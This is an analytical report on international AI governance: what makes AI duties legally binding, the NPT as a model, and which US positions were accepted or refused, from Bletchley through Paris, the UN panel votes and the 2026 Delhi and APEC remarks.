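# The United States, China and Frontier AI Firms on Binding International AI Duties

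## What makes an international AI duty binding?

Since 2023, governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed international agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several proposals are modeled on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons and opened their civil nuclear industries to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material. An AI equivalent would most need the consent of the United States and China, home to nearly all the leading developers or their parent companies.

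The NPT is an awkward model for an AI treaty because it mostly restrains states that did not have nuclear weapons, while the five that had them kept them. Advocates of an AI treaty usually see the danger at the frontier, in the next and more capable model, and a rule that bound only the countries behind would not address that danger. The leading states and firms would therefore have to accept limits on themselves that they could not drop when those limits became inconvenient. Whether they have shown any willingness to do so depends on what counts as accepting a duty, because officials and executives use "commitment", "accord" and "agreement" for things of very different legal weight.

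### Kinds of commitment

A treaty creates the strongest kind of international duty. Kirgis (1997), in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, defines a treaty in international law as an agreement between states, or bodies such as intergovernmental organisations, that the parties intend to have legal effect between them. An agreement that meets this definition is a treaty even if it is called a "convention" or a "protocol". A state that breaks a treaty is legally answerable to the other parties, which makes its duties under the treaty binding. A pledge is not binding in this sense, because its maker can abandon it without breaking any law.

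In US law, an executive agreement is an international agreement that a president concludes without the Senate vote that the constitution requires for treaties. Other countries can hold the United States to it as firmly as to a treaty. The law book chapter *Executive Agreements and Political Commitments* distinguishes agreements that rest on an earlier treaty, those that Congress authorises beforehand, those that Congress approves afterwards, and those that a president makes alone. The last kind is the most vulnerable to a change of president. Senate approval doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last either. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

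UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but they can have some legal value. In its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted that a resolution may help to prove a rule of customary law. Customary law grows out of what states do in the belief that they are obliged to. Whether a resolution helps to prove such a rule depends on its content, how the Assembly adopted it and whether states regard the rule as law. The Court found that the many resolutions condemning the use of nuclear weapons as illegal were insufficient to prove a customary rule, noting that several had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. By the same reasoning, an AI resolution that the United States or China voted against would be poor evidence of a legal duty on either.

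A political declaration is a joint text that governments endorse without creating legal obligations. It can still carry moral and political weight, and it can include precise terms and serious inspection, which a binding duty may lack. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set numerical limits for IAEA inspectors to check, but the US State Department described it as a set of political commitments, neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

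An oral understanding between leaders is harder to classify. Spoken commitments can be binding under international law. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given Denmark. But it is difficult to show that leaders intended to create a legal obligation when each government publishes its own account of the conversation, and most such understandings are best treated as political.

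A company pledge is the least binding kind of commitment. It is not an agreement between states, and the company that made it can rewrite it unless a contract or a national law attaches consequences to the pledge.

### How states and firms become bound

Signing a treaty is usually only the first step. Soto (2015), in *Congressional Research*, reproduces a Congressional Research Service summary of the American rules. A treaty in the constitutional sense binds the United States only after the Senate consents by a two-thirds majority, so slightly more than a third of the senators voting can block it. Congress can instead authorise an executive agreement. Many agreements of either kind are not "self-executing", which means that American agencies and courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to implement them.

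China's constitution has the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions, decide whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The president then ratifies them accordingly. The 1990 law on treaty procedure requires this process for political treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, among others, but lets the State Council, China's central government, approve many lesser agreements. The formal requirement is lower than the American one, and the Communist Party's leadership normally decides the matter before the committee votes. Still, ratification isn't automatic in either country. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the US Senate voted it down in 1999 and China's Standing Committee has never approved it.

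A company cannot normally join a treaty, because treaties are agreements between states and intergovernmental bodies. Treaty duties instead reach companies through national law. The state makes a commitment abroad, then applies it at home through statutes, licences or inspections. In the nuclear industry, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in *Treaties and Conventions* that its export licensing, and its help with IAEA inspections at the plants it licenses, serve to meet American obligations under the NPT. An AI treaty would need similar national measures. If the United States ratified one but Congress failed to pass the implementing law, the country might be in breach even though OpenAI or Anthropic had broken no rule.

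### The NPT bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states, which had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states under this definition, and no other country can qualify. In *Legally bound*, a 2022 IAEA explainer, Liou counts 191 parties, including these five.

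Five articles carry the exchange between the two classes.

- Article I forbids the nuclear five to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear state make or acquire them. It puts no limit on what they build for themselves.
- Article II forbids the non-nuclear parties to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or to seek help in making them.
- Article III obliges the non-nuclear parties to accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It also forbids every party, the five included, to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.
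- Article IV preserves the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for that purpose.
- Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The non-nuclear states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would negotiate about their own arsenals.

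The inequality is plainest in inspection. A non-nuclear party must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Liou explains that such a party declares all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities and runs a national system to account for it. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and lets them take environmental samples. The NPT requires none of this from the five nuclear-weapon states. They have instead made voluntary-offer agreements, under which each state offers certain facilities and the IAEA selects from among them, according to the agency's *Safeguards agreements*.

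The offer is voluntary, but the resulting safeguards agreement is binding, and the US Senate consented to the American one in 1980. In practice, the agreements cover few facilities. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, took a list of the facilities under safeguards in the five states from the IAEA's annual report for 2022. China had a power reactor and an enrichment plant on the list. The United States has more than ninety power reactors, but its one listed facility was a storage facility.

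The five made these offers partly for commercial reasons. Non-nuclear states feared that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against uninspected competitors. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, describes the offers as a way to allay that concern. They are a mixed precedent for AI. Leading states let inspectors into some of their own plants, but they chose which plants to offer, and the inspections were never meant to limit their weapons.

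An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of them can block a change to its own duties. Any party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea invoked that right in 2003.

### Four questions, put to Articles III and VI

Articles III and VI are in the same treaty and have the same legal force, but they differ greatly in practice. The difference becomes clear when we ask who is bound, what they must do, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

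Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds every non-nuclear party and, through that party's national law, every operator of a nuclear plant on its territory. The duty is specific. It covers all relevant nuclear material in peaceful use and sets a timetable. A state that joins now must open talks with the IAEA by the day it joins and have a safeguards agreement in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. A few states have missed that deadline by many years. The IAEA reported that three non-nuclear parties still had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

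The IAEA checks compliance through inspectors who have a legal right of access. If they cannot do their work, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. These arrangements are strong by the standards of international law, but the current case of Iran suggests that much depends on whether the Council imposes sanctions.

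The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities that month, and Iran then kept inspectors out of the damaged ones. A year later, the board recorded in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had remedied nothing and that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). By then, for more than a year, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

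Iran responds that the strikes have made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, but repeated its commitment to resume safeguards once conditions allowed.

The IAEA's referral of Iran to the Security Council will probably produce no action, because Russia and China voted against it and both can veto action in the Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with the referral of 2006, after which the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The same procedure has so far produced nothing this time because the permanent members want something different. The problem would be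 worse for an AI treaty, since the United States and China both hold vetoes and the Council could not enforce a duty against either of them.

Article VI binds more states than Article III because it covers every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, but its obligation is much less definite. Its only reference to time is that the arms race should end "at an early date", and it sets no deadline or schedule of reductions.

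The International Court of Justice read Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as strictly as its wording allows. The General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges split seven to seven on the hardest part of that question, and the president's casting vote decided it, but they were unanimous on Article VI. They held that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and also "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, so endless talks would not satisfy the duty. The precise result they required was nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, but they set no date for it and found no state in breach. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) also explains that advisory opinions give legal advice to the UN body that requests them and do not directly settle disputes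 between states.

No inspectorate checks compliance with Article VI. The nearest thing to a check is the review conference that the treaty's parties hold every five years, which works by consensus. The one in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Its president revised the draft four times over four weeks. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the revisions removed or weakened in the section on disarmament, including criticism of states that expand or modernise their arsenals and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the final draft and blamed Iran for the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament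 looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both the Iran war and the five states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament.

Article VI sets no penalty for a breach. The consequences have been political. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states after the conference that they were wrong to expect others to keep their non-proliferation duties while neglecting their own. Courts have done little to enforce the duty. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought claims over disarmament against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, and in 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases without ruling on whether anyone had broken the duty to negotiate. The claims against the United States and China never became cases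 because neither government consented to the Court's hearing them.

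## What did the United States accept and refuse up to the Paris summit of 2025?

Between November 2023 and September 2024, the Biden administration joined three prominent international texts on AI: the Bletchley Declaration, a UN General Assembly resolution that American diplomats had drafted, and a Council of Europe treaty. Only the treaty could create binding duties, and it has created none for the United States so far. In February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, his administration declined to endorse a fourth text, the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. That statement contained no binding duties, so the United States was not refusing such duties by declining it, although the decision is commonly read that way.

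### Two texts without legal force

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States and China among the 28 countries that endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because developers fail to control them, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China had not previously endorsed the same description of the danger.

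The signatories agreed on much less about what to do. They resolved to study the risks together and to build policies in their own countries, while recognising that these might differ with national circumstances and law. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The declaration is not binding, and it contains no capability threshold, deadline, inspection or penalty, so a breach would be hard to identify. Companies made their own pledges at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, which this report covers with the firms' other duties.

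The General Assembly adopted the American resolution on 21 March 2024 without a vote. China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, urges help for poorer countries and excludes military AI. Its strongest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

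Under the International Court of Justice's test for General Assembly resolutions, the consensus behind this one counts in favour of treating it as evidence of customary law, but its content counts against doing so. Most of the text only encourages states to act, and the passage on human rights mainly asks them to respect law that already applied to them. The resolution would therefore be weak evidence that the United States owes anyone a new duty concerning frontier models. The understanding that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons was also political, and it would be weak evidence of such a duty too.

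### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) calls the convention the first binding global treaty on AI.

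The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) mostly sets aims and lets each state choose the means. A party must "adopt or maintain measures" so that activities involving AI respect human rights, privacy and equality, and so that nobody uses AI to undermine elections or the courts. If an AI system could significantly affect someone's human rights, that person must have enough information to contest decisions based on the system, and somewhere to complain.

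Article 16 comes closest to addressing the concerns of people who want a treaty on frontier AI. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. Each government decides whether a given model needs testing. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the treaty doesn't single out the most capable models or limit how capable a model may become.

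Three exclusions narrow the treaty further.

- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is outside it too, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

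Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the first of these as a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, given the understanding attached to it, but a state that invokes the exemption also escapes the treaty's reporting and oversight for that activity. The third exclusion may matter as much for frontier AI. On its face, it covers a company training a new and more powerful model, because that is research on a system not yet available for use. The treaty would therefore mostly start to apply after training, which is the step that worries advocates of limits.

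### The choice over private companies

Companies develop nearly all frontier models, so the treaty's value for frontier AI depends heavily on how it treats companies. Under Article 3, the treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

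The declarations so far show how wide the choice is. Norway has undertaken to apply the obligations to private actors. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, the 2024 law that already regulates companies selling or using AI in Europe. Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures, which it has not specified.

The United States was largely responsible for this arrangement. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Israel, had pressed from the first day to limit the treaty to public bodies. When the European Union objected, American negotiators proposed an opt-in, so that the treaty would cover private companies only in states that chose to include them. The final text is a compromise that requires every party to address the private sector but does not require any party to apply the treaty's detailed obligations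 to companies.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which reconstructs the negotiations partly from interviews, finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated them and that the Biden administration wanted a binding treaty. The administration saw a chance to agree with other democracies on how governments should and should not use AI, and to set those democracies apart from China. American officials were wary of rules for companies because Congress had not decided on any. The administration could act only within existing law, and it did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy.

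Like the United States, Germany, France, several other EU members and the Commission preferred a loose text. According to Hoxtell, they thought broad participation more important than demanding provisions. They could accept weaker terms because the AI Act would bind companies in their own market whatever the treaty contained. Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that a treaty without enforceable rights might become a declaration of principles. Hoxtell thinks the flexibility makes the treaty adaptable and easier to join, but the exemptions for companies and national security will probably limit its effect.

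The treaty's provisions for checking compliance are light. Each party designates its own independent oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, then periodically. The treaty creates no international inspectors. Parties that disagree about compliance must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means, and no court can impose one. A party can leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. The treaty's duties are binding but vague, closer to the NPT's article on disarmament than to its article on safeguards.

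### Signed but not ratified

As with most treaties, the American signature was only a first step toward becoming a party. Until it ratifies, a signatory should not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. This duty is real but limited, and it would not require the United States to pass a law, file a report or test a model.

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed the United States as having signed but not ratified the treaty, with no declaration about private companies. A state can wait until ratification to make that declaration. If the United States ratifies, it could also use the one reservation the treaty permits, which lets a federal country accept the obligations in line with its division of powers between the central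 government and the states.

The treaty does not yet bind anyone else either, because it needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The Council of Europe lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. China has not signed the treaty and took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

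Trump has not formally repudiated the American signature on the AI convention. In January 2026 he ordered the country out of 66 international bodies and agreements, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory commission on constitutional law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not mention the AI convention. That omission is not evidence of support, because the underlying review covered treaties to which the United States is a party, and it has never been a party to this one.

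### The statement in Paris

France and India hosted the third large AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers had widened the subject beyond safety to the economy, the environment and access to the technology, and the closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, reflects this. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it with a list of signatories.

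The statement sets six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- steering AI towards good outcomes for jobs and growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

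The statement also adds some practical projects, including a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work, and an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent UN scientific panel. In a few lines on safety, they commended the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", without adding to them. The statement omits the warning of catastrophic harm that governments had endorsed at Bletchley.

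The Paris statement creates no legal obligation. Its signatories "recognize", "underline" and "take note", and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the member states' consent as "Approval of an NBI", apparently a non-binding instrument. A note at the top of the copy in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so even its non-binding aims didn't cover American or Chinese military programmes.

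The Canadian list has 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action gives 61 countries and the two unions, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories in all. Late additions probably explain the difference. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency had expected some. The United States and the United Kingdom are on none of these lists. China publicized its signature, which Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) mentions in its first sentence.

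As part of the Paris summit, the Council of Europe held a signing ceremony for its binding AI convention, according to the website of its secretary general, Alain Berset. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February, the day Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit. The United States had signed five months earlier, so the Trump administration did not have to decide in Paris whether to sign.

### Vance's argument

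The US delegation gave no immediate reason for not signing the statement, according to Pineau and colleagues. Vance's speech is the best guide to its thinking. Near the start of the transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He then argued that American AI should remain the world's standard and other countries' first choice, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that American AI must be free of ideological bias and censorship, and that AI should make workers more productive without replacing them.

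The second point matters most for international duties. In support of it, Vance argued that the United States led because its open regulatory environment had let companies experiment and invest. He cited European law as a warning, saying that the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, burdened American companies with rules on removing content. He also said that the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, left small firms with endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users instead. He added that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

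Vance was also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, because he thought they were very often the ones already ahead in the market. When a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. That is a fair question to ask of the treaties that frontier firms have proposed. But a rule can benefit both, and one that applied only to the very largest models would spare the startups and graduate students whom Vance wanted to protect.

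Finally, he said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. The United States, he said, would protect its AI and chips and "close pathways to adversaries" seeking such capabilities. He warned the other delegations that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country, but his examples of subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment point to China, whose consent an AI treaty would need.

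Vance did not reject international rules in principle. He said that trust between countries required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it. Near the end of his speech, he conceded that safety concerns need not all be abandoned, but said the focus had to be on opportunity. He did not say what such a regime would require of the United States.

### Britain's different reasons

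Britain did not sign the same statement either, for partly opposite reasons. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. HRD also reported the complaint about practical clarity. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest and was joining other initiatives at the summit.

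Critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to the new American administration. Britain's public explanation can't rule that out, but it is consistent with the country's record. Britain had organised the Bletchley summit around the safety risks of frontier AI, and it had signed the Council of Europe treaty in Vilnius on the same day as the United States. A government with those priorities could reasonably find the Paris text lacking in substance.

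### What the refusal shows

The Paris signatures are almost useless as evidence of where countries stand on binding duties, and they can mislead by making China look more willing than the United States and Britain. China's signature created no legal obligations. The United States and Britain didn't sign in Paris, but both had already signed the only existing AI treaty, which China had not. Britain's case also shows that a government can reject a declaration for being too weak.

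The American refusal shows that the new administration would not endorse this agenda even though signing created no legal obligations. It probably objected to the statement's links between AI and sustainability, inequality, gender equality and a larger role for the UN. On 4 February, a week before the summit closed, Trump had ordered a review of American membership of all international organisations and treaties. Such a government might well reject a broad statement but still accept a narrow duty that served its own security. The summit offered no such duty, so the refusal does not show whether Washington would accept one.

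Most observers at the time saw the speech as a break with earlier US policy. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of European-style precaution. Shivaram (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, contrasted it with the Biden administration's more careful approach, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI. There is good evidence for this view. Fifteen months earlier, the United States had endorsed a declaration that referred to catastrophic harm, and it had then led the UN's first resolution on AI. At home, Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

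The argument that American policy was continuous rests on the treaty negotiations. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration, but it also worked for two years to keep international law from applying directly to American companies, and it signed the convention only once the text let each state make that choice for itself. By February 2025, no president had accepted an international duty that bound an American frontier developer. On this view, Paris changed the tone and ended the American habit of joining declarations, but the United States had no binding commitment to withdraw.

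Both views are partly right. The United States clearly broke with its earlier position on declarations, but it did not accept binding duties for companies either before or after that break. Its reasons changed, however, which matters for any future treaty. Biden's negotiators held back largely because Congress had passed no law that could support an international promise, and Congress could still pass one. Vance objected to the regulation itself, so a new statute would not answer his objection.

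## What has the United States refused since Paris, and why?

Since the Paris summit, the Trump administration has repeatedly refused to let international bodies govern AI. It did so at the UN Security Council in September 2025, at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 and before Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that November. No binding treaty was under consideration at these meetings, so the refusals were statements of principle. Some of the administration's reasons would rule out almost any AI treaty, while others would rule out only one run by the UN.

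### The AI Action Plan

The administration set out its policy on 23 July 2025 in its *AI Action Plan*, a list of measures for federal agencies. The plan opens by describing the United States as in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the winner will set global standards and gain both economically and militarily. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reproduces the opening in *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition of the plan with comments by its researchers.

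In the plan's international section, the administration criticised AI frameworks and strategies proposed by the UN, the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies. It said that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that in others Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

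The administration's remedy was to compete inside these bodies. ANSI (2025), the institute that coordinates American technical standards, quotes the instruction to use the country's position there to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches that promote innovation" and counter authoritarian influence. The administration was then planning to shape international AI governance, which suggests it had not rejected such governance altogether.

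The plan's main offer to other countries was that the United States would export chips, models, software and standards to all those willing to join "America's AI Alliance". PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* quotes that phrase and a warning that these countries would turn to America's rivals if their demand went unmet. Allies would also have to copy American export controls. If they sold China what American companies could not, Washington might respond with tariffs or by extending its own controls to their products. The plan recommended developing such controls with groups of partners rather than relying only on multilateral treaty bodies.

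The plan did acknowledge that the most powerful AI systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, and it told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate those systems for such risks. But it made this a task for the American government and created no duty to share the results with other countries or to hold a model back.

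### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

A month later, on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI each year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is an annual meeting for governments, companies and others. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can give orders to governments or companies.

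The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that no government asked for one. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* (2025) slightly overstates this by calling it unanimous endorsement, since a government may let a text pass that it doesn't much like.

The United States made its dislike of shared AI rules public on 24 September, at a Security Council debate on AI chaired by South Korea. In the United Nations transcript, one leader after another asks for such rules. Somalia's president wanted clear global standards and warned of "digital colonialism" in Africa. The Greek prime minister said that earlier generations had built institutions to govern nuclear energy and weapons, and that AI now needed new mechanisms too.

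Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by an international body to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* contrasts his statement with the support for oversight elsewhere in the debate. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* adds that he saw no route to a flourishing future in "bureaucratic management". He also dismissed the risks that might justify global rules. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he called existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, an "ideological fixation", alongside social equity and climate "catastrophism".

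The General Assembly held the Dialogue's launch meeting the next day. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on handling future AI disasters.

On 12 February 2026 the United States went beyond criticism and voted against the appointment of the scientific panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while China and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The vote is stronger evidence of the administration's attitude than the Paris refusal, because the proposal was so modest that no government would have to follow the panel's reports.

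### Delhi and Shenzhen

Eight days later, Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) led with his rejection of global governance. The full speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), is the best single statement of the administration's reasoning. He complained that the UN's Dialogue and too many similar forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He said AI governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people.

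Kratsios also told the other delegations not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this rules out almost any agreement, because one without legal force could be called symbolic and one with legal force could be called a sacrifice of self-determination. He did not describe an international arrangement on AI risk that would avoid both objections.

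On 19 November 2026, Trump himself told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed, and would not allow, regulation that would control or stifle AI. He called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, his administration's name for all AI since September. He said it was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which needed careful management.

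Reports differ on which regulation Trump meant. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach's Associated Press report, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), also has "globalist". The Spanish news site Libertad Digital's *Trump defiende la inteligencia artificial* (2026) and the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) use the same word in translation.

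But a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the same words and credits the White House press pool, the small group of reporters who cover the president for the rest of the press. "Robust" and "globalist" sound alike, and one of them is probably a mishearing. "Globalist" fits better with what Kratsios had been saying for a year, but that is only circumstantial evidence.

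Whether Trump said "robust" or "globalist" matters more for American law than for a treaty. If he said "robust", he was also rejecting strict rules made by Congress, while "globalist" would leave more room for them. A treaty would need such rules to apply to American companies. In both versions he went on to reject "anything to control and stifle SI", and an international limit on frontier models could be described that way. As IANS notes, he announced no new order or bill, and leaders' remarks at APEC are not binding.

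### Sovereignty

The administration gives four main reasons for these refusals, and some would rule out more than others. It most often cites sovereignty. *Kratsios On AI*, the Lexington Institute's sympathetic account of the Security Council speech, takes the speech to mean that the UN will not dictate American AI policy. This objection is older than the dispute over AI. *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical essay from Nonzero, recalls that Trump has called global governance in general a form of "coercion and dominance".

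Defenders of treaties answer that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in its first judgment, in 1923, that the right to enter into international engagements is an attribute of sovereignty. No UN body could impose an AI treaty on the United States, which would have to ratify it first and could insist on a right to leave. This answer is weaker if the treaty created an agency that could write new rules by majority vote. A government that feared being outvoted could reasonably refuse to join such an agency and still accept a fixed list of duties.

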